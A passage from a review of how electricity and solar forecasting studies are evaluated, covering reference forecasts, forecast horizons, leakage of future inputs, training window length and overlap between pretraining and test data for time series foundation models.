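| 24 | Chronos-Bolt | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| 24 | Chronos-2 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| 168 | Chronos-Bolt | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| 168 | Chronos-2 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

A day ahead, the selected reference halved Chronos-Bolt's median gain but hardly changed its number of clear wins, because most of the gains were large enough to remain clear. A week ahead, the gains were already smaller, and the selected reference eliminated a third of Chronos-Bolt's clear wins.

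The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking based on clear wins. In the week-ahead forecasts, Chronos-Bolt had more clear wins than Chronos-2 over the weekly reference (21 against 18) but fewer over the selected reference (14 against 15). Chronos-2 had the lower MAE in 24 of the 30 cases when the two models were compared directly. Ranking models by how often they clearly beat a reference may therefore give a different result from comparing them with each other.

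The effect was largest in individual cases. In Tetouan's Zone 3 in the last quarter, the weekly reference had an MAE of 921.0, the selected reference 607.4 and Chronos-Bolt 543.8. Chronos-Bolt's MAE was therefore 41.0% lower than the weekly reference's and 10.5% lower than the selected one's. In Zone 1 in the same quarter, the selected reference had a higher MAE than the weekly one (865.8 against 814.0), so the models looked better when compared with it. Across the 30 week-ahead cases, the selected reference had a lower test MAE than the weekly one in 21, a higher one in five and the same in four.

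One Portuguese meter had exactly the same reading as a week earlier in 99.4% of the hours of 2014. The weekly reference's error is therefore close to zero for this meter, so a model with a tiny error can have a gain of minus several hundred percent. If the reference is always right, the gain is undefined. The study kept the meter in its counts and reported medians, which a single extreme value cannot distort much.

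The study also trained a regression and a LightGBM model on each series and kept whichever did better on validation data. Excluding the repetitive meter, the model it kept did worse than the selected reference in 19 of 26 cases a day ahead and 22 of 26 a week ahead. The study attributes this to its limited training setup. Even so, a paper that compared Chronos only with these trained models would have used a weaker reference than a weighted average of yesterday's and last week's values.

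The study describes its results as exploratory. The eight series come from only four collections, and several are related. The last quarter, which supplies the Tetouan example, was also the test period of an earlier pilot and had already been inspected when the four-quarter design was fixed. Both models belong to one family and may have been trained on some of the Portuguese data. The intervals are not corrected for the large number of comparisons. These weaknesses do not affect the arithmetic of changing a reference, but they limit how far the counts and median gains apply to other series and models.

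### The best blend in solar forecasting

Solar forecasters have done more to work out what a reference should be. They usually forecast the clear-sky index, which is the sunlight reaching the ground divided by the amount that would reach it under a cloudless sky. This removes the predictable effect of the sun's movement.

Suppose the index is 0.6 at nine in the morning and its long-run average is 0.8. For noon, persistence forecasts 0.6 and climatology forecasts 0.8. Persistence should be better if the weather changes slowly, and climatology if the index at nine is only weakly related to the index at noon. The autocorrelation ρ measures the strength of this relationship as the correlation between the index now and the index at a given lead time. It usually falls as the lead time grows.

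Yang (2019), in *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination*, derived how the two references and their best blend relate to ρ. If w is the weight on persistence and σ² the variance of the index, the mean squared error of the blend is:

MSE(w) = σ² × (1 + w² − 2wρ)

Persistence (w = 1) has a mean squared error of 2(1 − ρ)σ² and climatology (w = 0) has one of σ², so persistence is better when ρ is above 0.5. The error is lowest at w = ρ, where it is (1 − ρ²)σ². With ρ = 0.7 in the example, the blend forecasts 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. The table gives the RMSE of each reference as a multiple of σ.

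| Autocorrelation ρ | Persistence | Climatology | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Blending persistence and climatology reduces error most, relative to the better of the two, when the autocorrelation ρ at the forecast horizon is 0.5. At that value, a model with an RMSE of 0.80σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the series, has a skill score of 20% against either persistence or climatology, and 8% against the blend.

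The derivation assumes that the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the index stay constant. It also minimises squared error, so the same weight may not be best for MAE. The evaluator has to estimate ρ and the average from past data, or the reference forecast will use information that no forecaster had.

The idea of combining climatology and persistence is older than solar forecasting. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that meteorologists had known for about 30 years that the combination is more accurate than either forecast alone, but that this had surprisingly little effect on how they evaluated forecasts. He expected skill scores for many operational weather forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted the combination as their reference.

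Solar forecasting papers have also used the same name for different reference forecasts. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) found that "smart persistence" meant the latest clear-sky index in one paper and an average of several recent values in another. It also found that persistence based on a limited number of past values does worse than climatology beyond a certain lead time. A regional comparison, *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (2022), tested several references on hourly and ten-minute data and recommended the blend for both. The blend had almost the same error as a linear combination of recent measurements.

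### A strong reference or a standard one

Murphy and Yang both favour the most accurate simple forecast as the reference. *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), in which Yang tested references at 32 sites worldwide for a year, explains that a weaker reference exaggerates skill. Authors who can choose their own reference have an incentive to pick a weak one, and the Tetouan case shows that a weak reference can turn a 10% gain into a 41% gain.

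A standard reference is useful because readers can recognise it and nobody can tune it. If every paper searches for its own strongest reference, skill scores from different papers have different denominators. A search on a short validation period can also pick the wrong reference, as in Tetouan's Zone 1. Lago and colleagues recommend the weekly reference for prices because it is simple to compute and reflects the weekly cycle. These are reasons of convenience, and on EnergyBench's prices the daily reference had less than half the error of the weekly one.

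In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) recommend a reference that works on any data, needs no special knowledge and is the most accurate of the simple options. These criteria can conflict, and the researchers would give up a slight gain in accuracy for simplicity. They also advise forecasters to test all the available references for their own setting. This helps forecasters avoid overstating a model's gain, but it makes papers harder to compare because their references may differ.

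The best blend seems to be a good reference forecast, since it is strong and its formula is fixed. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends using it with RMSE so that researchers can compare forecasts across places and periods "with appropriate caveats". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain one of these caveats in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*. The usual skill score treats an error of zero as the best possible result, but some weather is impossible to predict. Suppose the reference has an RMSE of 100 watts per square metre at two sites, and the best achievable RMSE is 40 at one and 80 at the other. A model with RMSEs of 70 and 90 has skill scores of 30% and 10%, even though it achieves half of the possible improvement at each site.

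Liu and colleagues therefore propose dividing the improvement by the largest possible improvement. This requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error, which they based on how quickly two slightly different runs of a weather model drift apart. The result depends on that weather model, so it is hard to use as a routine standard.

A standard reference also doesn't make two papers comparable if their test periods differ. Marcjasz, Lago and Weron (2020), in *Neural networks in day-ahead electricity price forecasting*, used the weekly reference and the same five price data sets as Lago and colleagues. Their best network had an rMAE of 0.447 on German prices, against 0.395 for the best network of Lago and colleagues. But Marcjasz and colleagues describe the German test period as the last 728 days of data, which end in December 2017, while their list of test dates ends in December 2016. The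 two scores may therefore cover different years.

Comparing a model with a strong reference or a standard simple one does not show users whether it beats the forecasts they already have. In EnergyBench, the best single foundation models had over 80% less error than the weekly reference on wind and over 60% less on solar. Yet in Belgium and the Netherlands, where grid operators publish wind and solar forecasts before the auction closes, the best of these models had 16% to 22% more error than the operators' forecasts.

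A paper on a single series can satisfy both sides by printing the MAE of each reference, because readers can then convert a gain from one to another:

New gain = 1 − (1 − old gain) × (old reference's MAE ÷ new reference's MAE)

For Chronos-Bolt in Tetouan's Zone 3, this is 1 − 0.590 × 921.0/607.4, or 10.5%. The conversion also works for a geometric mean over several series if the paper also gives the references' errors as geometric means. It doesn't work for an arithmetic mean of ratios, because the reader would need the errors for each series.

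## Forecast horizon and the information a model may use

Changing the forecast horizon gives a model a different task, whereas changing the reference forecast rescales errors the model has already made. A change of horizon can therefore reverse a ranking even on a single series with a single metric. Papers often describe the task with a label such as "24-hour forecast", which can refer to several tasks of very different difficulty.

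### What a 24-hour forecast can mean

*Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Xing and Kaheh, 2026) compares five types of model on hourly demand. The inputs include the previous hour's demand, so each forecast reaches one hour ahead, and the model receives a new measurement before making the next. Plotting 24 of these forecasts gives a curve for a whole day, but the model could not have produced that curve the evening before because it needs measurements taken during the day.

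Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, set a harder task. At midnight (Dutch winter time), each model forecasts all of the next 24 hours of electricity consumption for a university building in Delft. They removed the previous hour's consumption from the inputs because, from the second hour onwards, it would not have been measured yet. They kept consumption 24 and 168 hours earlier.

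A forecast made at midnight comes too late for buying power in the day-ahead market, because the auction closed twelve hours earlier. Lead times in EnergyBench therefore start at twelve and a half hours.

A paper could call any of these a 24-hour forecast. Carmona and Yang (2022), in *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power*, avoid the problem by giving four properties of their day-ahead data for Texas: a 12-hour lead time, a 24-hour horizon, hourly resolution and a daily update. (Lead time here means the gap before the first predicted hour.)

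A reader who knows these four properties still doesn't know how old the newest data are. At 11:30, a model in EnergyBench has prices up to the end of the day, because the previous day's auction set them. It has load, wind and solar output only up to 10:30, because Genov and colleagues allow an hour for publication. The first quarter-hour of the next day therefore immediately follows the last known price but starts thirteen and a half hours after the last known load.

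The resolution of the data also affects comparisons. A horizon of 24 steps is a day with hourly data and six hours with quarter-hourly data. Errors within an hour can also cancel when researchers average quarter-hourly values into hourly ones. Suppose one model's errors in the four quarter-hours of an hour are +40, −20, +10 and −30 MW, and another model is 10 MW too high in all four. The quarter-hourly MAE is 25 MW for the first model and 10 MW for the second. On the hourly average, the first model has no error and the second is still 10 MW too high, so the ranking reverses.

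### When two error curves cross

Suppose that at a lead time of h hours, model A has an average error of 1 + 0.2h and model B has an average error of 3 + 0.05h. Model A might rely on the latest load, which loses its value within hours, and model B on the calendar and the weather forecast. Counting to the end of each predicted hour, a forecast made at midnight for the coming day covers lead times of 1 to 24 hours, and a forecast made at noon for the next day covers 13 to 36. Model A has the lower average error over the first range (3.5 against 3.6), and model B has the lower average error over the second (4.2 against 5.9).

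| Task | Lead times (hours) | A's average error | B's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast every hour | 1 | **1.20** | 3.05 |
| New forecast every six hours | 1 to 6 | **1.70** | 3.18 |
| One forecast at midnight | 1 to 24 | **3.50** | 3.63 |
| One forecast at noon for the next day | 13 to 36 | 5.90 | **4.23** |

The two curves cross at a lead time of about 13 hours. A is much more accurate if it gets new data every hour, and B is much more accurate if the forecast is made at noon. Testing both models with hourly updates would therefore lead a company that bids in the day-ahead market to choose the wrong one.

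A's midnight average error is only about 3% lower than B's. But in the first hour A's error is 1.2 against B's 3.05, and in the last hour it is 5.8 against 4.2. A forecaster who used A for the first 13 hours and B for the rest would have an average error of 3.11, lower than that of either model alone. This difference between the models would be visible in a plot of the errors by lead time, but it is not visible in the two averages.

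A plot of error against lead time can be misleading if the model runs only once a day, because each lead time then always falls at the same time of day. A solar forecast made at 11:30 has no error at midnight, when the lead time is 12.5 hours, and a large error at noon the next day, when it is 24.5 hours. This difference is due more to the daily cycle of sunlight than to the lead time. Starting forecasts at every hour of the day avoids the problem.

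The ranking of simple forecasts also changes with the horizon. Veit and colleagues note that persistence is hard to beat at short horizons with fine-grained data, but in the solar example of the previous section, climatology is more accurate once the autocorrelation falls below 0.5.

### Where published rankings turn and where they hold

The pooled estimate by Hopf and colleagues was too imprecise to show how horizon affects load forecasting errors, so studies that test the same models at several horizons provide better evidence.

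*Multi-day-ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Beran, Vogler and Weber, 2021) forecasts German hourly prices for 2016, from one to seven days ahead, using only information available at 11:40 on the day of the forecast. Its models are regressions with different inputs. Some use recent prices, some use the expected residual load (demand minus wind power, solar power and net trade with other countries), and some use the price that a cost model estimates from fuel costs, available power plants and expected demand.

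Most models come in two versions. The recursive version learns to forecast one day ahead, then uses its own forecasts as inputs to forecast later days. The direct version has separate coefficients for each number of days ahead. The table gives the MAE in euros per MWh for five of the models. Bold marks the lowest error for each day, both among these five and in the whole study.

| Inputs | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
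|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent prices (recursive) | 4.27 | 5.39 | 5.78 | 6.01 | 6.09 | 6.13 | 6.21 |
| Residual load (recursive) | 5.33 | 5.37 | 5.42 | 5.53 | 5.76 | 6.15 | 6.51 |
| Cost model (direct) | 4.14 | 4.91 | 4.75 | **4.67** | **4.86** | **5.23** | 5.60 |
| Cost model and recent prices (direct) | 3.68 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.70 | 4.89 | 5.26 | **5.56** |
| All of these (direct) | **3.58** | **4.55** | **4.74** | 4.90 | 5.16 | 5.64 | 5.98 |

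The model with every input is the most accurate for the first three days, although its lead on the third is only one cent. By the seventh day its error has grown by 67%, compared with 35% for the model that uses only the cost estimate. A study of only one-day-ahead forecasts would have ranked the cost-only model well behind, even though that model would have been better for a company that plans its power plants several days ahead.

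In the first two rows, the model with recent prices and the one with residual load have almost the same average MAE over the seven days (€5.70 and €5.72), but which one is better depends on the day. The model with recent prices is better by more than a euro on day 1 and slightly better on days 6 and 7, while the model with residual load is better on days 2 to 5.

The overall averages reported by Beran and colleagues also cover two different horizons. The recursive models' figures match the average of days 1 to 7, while the direct models' figures match the average of days 2 to 7, perhaps because the two versions are identical on day 1. Leaving out the easiest day raises the direct models' average error and reverses some comparisons. With recent prices and residual load as inputs, the reported error is €5.48 for the recursive version and €5.70 for the direct one, but over all seven days the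 direct version averages €5.46, which is marginally better. The paper's main conclusion, that models combining the cost estimate with other information do best, still holds after this correction.

Load rankings seem steadier, though there is less evidence. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) compared seven models on demand in ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, at 24 and 168 hours ahead. All the models had higher errors a week ahead, but the ranking was broadly the same, and the foundation models Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 ranked highest at both horizons. Errors rose proportionally more for TinyTimeMixer and Prophet.

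This agreement holds mostly for groups of models. The differences between the three best foundation models were not statistically significant a day ahead, so their order could change at 168 hours without meaning much. Each average is also based on 21 forecast windows, and the paper gives no table of the week-ahead errors. Similarly, both models in the Chronos study from the previous section beat simple references less often a week ahead than a day ahead.

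The university building study cannot add to this evidence because it tests only one horizon. Its best model, the foundation model TimesFM 3.0, had an MAE 43% lower than the weekly reference for forecasts made at midnight. That is little evidence of how the models would rank if the forecasts were made at noon the day before.

### Weather that nobody could have known

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a model must predict, and the information set is all the data available when the forecast is made, including weather forecasts already issued. The information set should not include the weather that later occurred, but many studies use it because measurements are easier to find than old forecasts. Beran and colleagues found no public archive of German wind and solar forecasts for more than one day ahead, and had to get theirs from a commercial provider.

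Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, used weather forecasts to predict the load of 200 local feeders in Germany, but reanalysis data for a whole transmission area. (A reanalysis reconstructs past weather from observations and a weather model, so it contains information that no forecaster had.)

If every model in a comparison is given the exact future values of inputs such as temperature, the absolute errors would be too low, but the ranking of the models might still hold. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested whether it does in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*. They forecast load a day ahead for New England, California and an anonymous American utility, over a year in each case. They first gave the models the exact future values of the inputs, then added random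 errors to those values.

At a noise level of 1, the random errors have the same standard deviation as the errors of a simple statistical forecast of that input. The table shows the MAE for New England of Chronos-2, after further training on the local data, and of TimesNet, a neural network trained only on that data.

| Future inputs | Chronos-2 | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | **229.8** | 264.0 |
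| Noise level 0.5 | **267.0** | 272.6 |
| Noise level 1 | 337.3 | **300.6** |
| Noise level 5 | 985.6 | **707.2** |
| None | **464.4** | 566.8 |

With exact inputs, Chronos-2 has 13% less error than TimesNet, but at noise level 1 it has 12% more. The order also reverses between levels 0.5 and 1 on the other two datasets. Chronos-2 appears to make better use of accurate inputs but to rely too heavily on inaccurate ones. At noise level 5, its error is more than twice its error with no future inputs.

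The noise is artificial, which limits what we can conclude about real forecasts. It is independent from one hour to the next, whereas a real temperature forecast that is two degrees too high at noon is usually still too high at one o'clock. Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it is unclear which noise level is closest to the error in a real weather forecast. The experiment still shows that giving every model the same perfect inputs can favour one of them.

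Vasulkar and colleagues found a much smaller effect with real forecasts. They ran TimesFM 3.0 on the same 57 days, first with weather station measurements and then with archived forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The MAE rose by 0.85%, from 19.97 to 20.14 kWh.

That is reassuring for this building, but the test could hardly have found a large effect because the model gained almost nothing, on average, from weather and calendar inputs. Its MAE without any of them was 20.01 kWh. The archived forecasts also lack issue times, so nobody can check whether an operator would have had each value at midnight. Vasulkar and colleagues state this limitation and don't claim that other models would be equally insensitive.

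Issue times matter because weather forecasts have their own lead times. EnergyBench lets models use a weather model run only after the usual publication delay. At 11:30, the newest available run from the European Centre started at midnight UTC, so in winter its forecasts for the next day look 23 to 47 hours ahead. A backtest that used the most recent archived forecast for each hour would give the models much better weather data than a trader had.

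Archived weather forecasts also don't show gaps that occur in live data. On six of the first 32 days of EnergyBench, the newest run of the German weather service's model arrived with values missing for the day to be forecast. Electricity models that used that weather model's values directly lost accuracy on those days, while those that used an average of three weather models lost very little.

### Forecasts that appear after the auction

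Price studies can make the same mistake with genuine forecasts that are published too late. European grid operators publish day-ahead forecasts of wind and solar output, which are useful inputs because plentiful wind and sunshine lower prices. EU rules give the operators until 18:00 to publish them, six hours after the auction closes. Genov and colleagues point out that several price studies have used them anyway.

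Publication times vary by country and by type of forecast. The French operator publishes its wind and solar forecasts at 16:15 and the German operators at 18:00, while the Belgian operator has one ready at 11:00. Load forecasts are safer to use, because operators have to publish them two hours before the auction closes. A study could therefore be justified in using an operator's load forecast but not the wind forecast from the same website.

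The later forecasts are clearly better than anything available at noon. Genov and colleagues compared the operators' final forecasts with their own models in Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany, and the final forecasts had 17% less error than the best model on wind and 14% less on solar. The comparison covers only wind and solar output, so it doesn't show how much a price model would gain from the late forecasts. A price model that uses them would probably improve, but one that uses only past prices would not, so a test with late inputs is biased towards models that use wind and solar forecasts.

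### The same models with and without weather

EnergyBench runs ten foundation models in two versions each, which makes it possible to measure how much the additional inputs affect accuracy. One version uses only past values of the series, and the other also uses weather forecasts and, for prices, the load forecast and fuel costs. Genov and colleagues scored both versions of each model on the same races over the first 32 days, in October and early November 2026.

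Errors fell for all ten models, by 37% to 51% overall, 64% to 73% on wind, 48% to 61% on solar and 15% to 34% on prices. On load, nine of the ten changed by between −13% and +4%, while TimesFM 2.5 got 31% worse.

Three of the models took part in the same 525 comparisons. The table gives their errors relative to the weekly reference and shows how much the extra inputs changed those errors.

| Model | Error without inputs | Error with inputs | Change on price | Change on wind | Change on solar | Change on load |
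|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | **0.569** | 0.295 | −34% | −67% | −57% | −4% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.573 | 0.362 | −15% | −65% | −48% | +31% |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.578 | **0.282** | −33% | −73% | −61% | −1% |

Without the inputs, the errors of TimesFM 3.0, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 are within 2% of each other, and TimesFM 3.0 is last. With the inputs, TimesFM 3.0 is first, and TimesFM 2.5 has 28% more error. TimesFM 3.0's lead over Chronos-2 is small enough to be chance, but its lead over TimesFM 2.5 is too large for that.

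That gap probably comes from how the models take in weather data. TimesFM 3.0 accepts future inputs directly. TimesFM 2.5 cannot, so Genov and colleagues fitted a regression to the last 28 days of inputs and had the model forecast what the regression left unexplained. Four weeks of data are too few to learn how load responds to weather that did not occur in that period, and the regression extrapolated badly. The ranking of models with inputs therefore partly reflects this workaround.

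On 8 October, Belgian wind farms produced more than 3 GW until midday. Without weather forecasts, Chronos-2 predicted less than 0.3 GW for the whole day because it carried forward the low output of the day before. With them, it anticipated the strong wind but predicted the evening drop too late. Genov and colleagues chose as their example a day on which weather forecasts helped more than usual. In the median wind or solar comparison, Chronos-2's error with weather forecasts was 41% of its error without them.

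The inputs mattered more than the choice of model. On the 18 days on which all 15 foundation models were tested, every model with the extra inputs had a lower error than every model without them. For wind and solar, a ranking of models that use only past output is therefore a poor guide to which model a trader should use, since traders would always have a weather forecast.

The benefit of future inputs is harder to judge for load. The small changes in EnergyBench come from one mild month, when heating and air conditioning probably had little effect on demand. Kaljevic and colleagues tested Chronos-2 over whole years without further training and found larger gains from exact future inputs: 46% in New England, 20% for the anonymous utility and 9% in California. These gains are higher than a real forecaster could expect, because no forecaster has exact inputs, and in New England the inputs included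 the operator's own load forecast. With noise added to the inputs at level 1, the gain for the utility fell to 10%, and in California the inputs raised the error by 21%. A year of EnergyBench results, with real weather forecasts in both summer and winter, would be better evidence than either study offers.

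## Training history and which model looks best

"Dataset size" can mean how much past data a model learns from, or how much later data researchers test it on. The regression by Hopf and colleagues counted the two together. This section covers the training history, which changes the forecasts themselves and can therefore change which model looks best.

### Why more history can hurt

With only a few days of training data, one or two unusual days can badly distort a model's coefficients. More days make the estimates more stable, and a model with many coefficients needs more of them. But older days may come from a market with cheaper gas or fewer solar panels, so a model trained on them can learn patterns that no longer hold.

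Suppose the price level rises by €0.05 a day, and daily prices vary around it with a standard deviation of €10. Model S has 2 coefficients and misses a weekly pattern, which adds a typical error of €4. Model C has 14 coefficients and captures the pattern. Estimating k coefficients from n days adds a squared error of about k × 10²/n. Neither model follows the rise, and the average training day is (n + 1)/2 days old, so both forecasts are also too low by €0.05 × (n + 1)/2. The table shows the square root of the summed squared errors, leaving out the €10 of variation that no model could forecast.

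| Days of history | Model S (€) | Model C (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | **4.82** | 6.88 |
| 60 | **4.65** | 5.07 |
| 120 | 5.18 | **4.56** |
| 364 | 9.99 | **9.33** |

A paper would rank S first if both models were trained on 60 days of data, but C first if both were trained on 120 days. The two models perform best with different lengths of history, and both perform worst with the longest.

### Two coefficients and six days of data

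In *Size Matters*, Fezzi and Mosetti (2020) tested this on hourly day-ahead prices from Nord Pool and the Italian exchange for 2014 to 2016. They compared eleven models, from a naive forecast (the weekday mix described earlier) to a neural network with 64 parameters. The simplest regression had two coefficients and predicted the price from the grid operator's load forecast alone. They used a separate version of each model for each hour of the day, so each day of history gave each version one observation.

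For every model and hour, Fezzi and Mosetti tried training windows of up to 350 days, starting from the shortest that allowed a fit, plus one that grew by a day every day. They forecast 2015 with each window, kept the one with the lowest MAE, and tested it on 2016. For comparison, they also fitted every model on a 300-day window, since most price studies use a preset window of between six months and a year. The table shows the 2016 MAEs of four of the models, averaged across hours, in euros per MWh.

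| Model | Nord Pool, 300 days | Nord Pool, chosen window | Italy, 300 days | Italy, chosen window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 2.53 | 2.53 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Regression, 2 coefficients | 6.45 | **1.97** | 10.09 | 4.23 |
| Regression, 3 coefficients | 2.83 | 2.16 | 5.47 | 4.48 |
| Regression, 14 coefficients | **2.15** | 2.05 | **3.96** | **3.95** |

(For the largest regression, the paper's own summary prints 2.09 and 4.06 for the chosen windows, which leaves the order unchanged.)

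When trained on 300 days of Nord Pool data, the two-coefficient regression had three times the error of the 14-coefficient one. But with its chosen training window, which was nearly always six days, the two-coefficient regression had the lowest average error of all eleven models and was the best in 13 of the 24 hours.

This makes sense because the price that goes with a given load shifts over the months as fuel costs and reservoir levels change. Over six days it hardly changes, so the regression's constant term can account for the factors it leaves out. A regression fitted to 300 days averages many different price levels. The largest regression already includes recent prices, which reflect the current price level, so the length of its training window matters much less.

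In Italy, the largest regression still performed best overall, and the two-coefficient one was best in only two hours. In both markets, simple models and short training windows did better in the volatile daytime hours than at night, when prices are steadier and longer windows helped.

Fezzi and Mosetti also compared the best model for each hour under the two approaches. Choosing the window beforehand gave a lower error in 39 of the 48 hours, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in 18 of them. This count probably overstates the method's advantage, because they list the model with the lowest 2016 error for each hour, although they write that they picked the models on 2015 results. At hour 10 on Nord Pool, they list the two-coefficient regression, but the largest regression was best in 2015. Using the largest one would have given an MAE of €3.41 instead of the €3.19 they report,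 though €3.41 is still lower than the €3.83 of the best model with 300 days. The table above doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same models throughout and the windows did come from 2015.

### Averaging over several windows

The best training window for one year may not be the best for the next. In three of the night hours on Nord Pool, the largest regression model did worse with its chosen window than with 300 days. Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the window. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) notes that most price studies choose its length arbitrarily. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) settles on 728 days after limited tests and describes the best choice as the subject of "lively discussion".

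One remedy is to fit the same model to several training windows and average the forecasts, as Lago and colleagues did with the four versions of their regression. The table gives the MAEs in each market's currency.

| Market | 56 days | 84 days | 1,092 days | 1,456 days | Average of the four forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 1.964 | 1.952 | 1.993 | 1.990 | **1.738** |
| PJM | 3.477 | 3.467 | 3.098 | 3.095 | **3.013** |
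| Belgium | 6.924 | 6.798 | 6.594 | 6.634 | **6.140** |
| France | 4.681 | 4.575 | 4.250 | 4.378 | **3.980** |
| Germany | 4.283 | 4.180 | 3.930 | 3.988 | **3.609** |

On Nord Pool, training on 84 days of history beat training on three years by 2%. In PJM, the American market, training on 84 days gave 12% more error than three years did. The Nord Pool result also depends on the metric, since the two long windows did better on RMSE. It is slightly surprising that 84 days work, since each hourly regression then has 84 observations for 247 possible inputs, and only the LASSO penalty makes the fit possible.

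Averaging the forecasts from different training windows beat the best single window in all five markets, by 3% to 11%. The forecasts have different errors, so some of them cancel.

Averaging also changes how the neural networks compare with regression. The best network had 3% to 12% less error than the best single-window regression, but at most 2% less than the averaged regression, and in France about 3% more. Averaging the networks as well restores their lead. But every network was trained on four years of data, so nobody can tell from these results how a network trained on 84 days would rank.

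Serafin and Nitka averaged forecasts from six training windows, three of 16 weeks or less and three of about two years. In Germany, the average had 5% to 18% lower RMSE than a single two-year window in each year from 2021 to 2024. The gain was largest in 2023, when a two-year window still included the extreme prices of the 2022 energy crisis. In New England in 2024, however, the average was 3% worse.

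ARHNN, the study's main method, trains on the days from the past two years that most resemble the day ahead in recent prices, fuel costs and expected load. It repeats this for several sample sizes and averages the forecasts. In Germany, this cut the RMSE by a further 2% to 5% compared with the six-window average. The best number of training days was often below 100 in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower.

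*Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices* (2022) presents a method that detects dates when the behaviour of prices changed and trains only on selected periods between them. On German prices, it was more accurate than the usual approaches, including an early version of ARHNN, but took about six times as much computing time as using a single window.

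In *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, Zaborowski and Weron compared break-point detection with averaging in four European markets from 2023 to 2025. The five best methods on MAE all combined forecasts from several training windows. A single 728-day window ranked outside the top five on MAE but third on RMSE, so the case for averaging was weaker on RMSE.

### Models that arrive already trained

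The developers of a foundation model have already estimated its parameters, so the model uses the local history only as an input. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that a short history is therefore less of a disadvantage for a foundation model than for a model trained from scratch.

In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) trained six general-purpose neural networks from scratch on American prices from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on 2025. Five of the six had a higher MAE than a seasonal naive forecast, which scored 5.79. Chronos-2, with load, solar and fuel inputs but no further training, scored 4.11. CING-LEAR, a regression designed for electricity prices, scored 4.20 with the same three years of history, so the networks may have done poorly more because of their design or tuning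 than because the history was too short.

Results for German prices are similar. *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) compares two foundation models with models trained only on the German data. According to the literature review in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, the foundation models were the most accurate after further training on local data, but a carefully configured network without pretraining came close.

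Varying the length of the training history is a better way to measure its effect. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) does this for load, wind and solar power, training each model on 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the 2017 data. A plot of error against the amount of data can show where a model trained from scratch catches up with a pretrained one, if it does.

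### Overlap between pretraining and test data

Pretraining creates a new problem because developers may have trained a model on the same data that researchers later use to test it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the training and test data of 22 foundation models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these datasets had never been used to pretrain or further train any of the models.

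Electricity data are among the main examples Meyer and colleagues give. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as an unseen test. Researchers who check only dataset names may also miss an overlap between training and test data, because one widely used collection of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in some archives and "ECL" in another. Meyer and colleagues cite a paper that tested foundation models on this collection even though all of them had been pretrained on it.

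The best-known evidence on how much overlap between training and test data helps comes from *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a forecasting benchmark. The paper compared the foundation model Moirai, which had been trained on some of the benchmark's test data, with a version retrained without them. According to a summary by Meyer and colleagues, the original's MAPE was 8 percentage points lower on short horizons and 29 points lower on long ones. The largest version of Moirai benefited most from the overlap.

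These averages are not very reliable. They come from results on road traffic and taxis, and six pairs of scores appear under two datasets, which looks like a copying error. The two versions of Moirai were also trained on different data collections overall, so the overlap may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested Chronos on American rain gauges, some of which are in its published training data. They compared its errors on 299 stretches of records from the gauges in the training data with its errors on 300 stretches from similar gauges outside it, over the same years. The first group was slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for that, they estimate that any advantage from having trained on a gauge's records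 was below 5.2% of the model's training loss, or 5.7% allowing for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

Yang and colleagues also planted copies of series in the training data of six models. Five of them showed a detectable advantage after 8 to 80 exposures, but Moirai never did. They estimate that each day of a rain record appears about once in Chronos's normal training. This is reassuring about a single exposure, but the evidence covers only daily rainfall and, for the main comparison, one family of models. A popular electricity dataset that appears in a training collection under several names might get many more exposures. Yang and colleagues do not claim that overlap is harmless in general.

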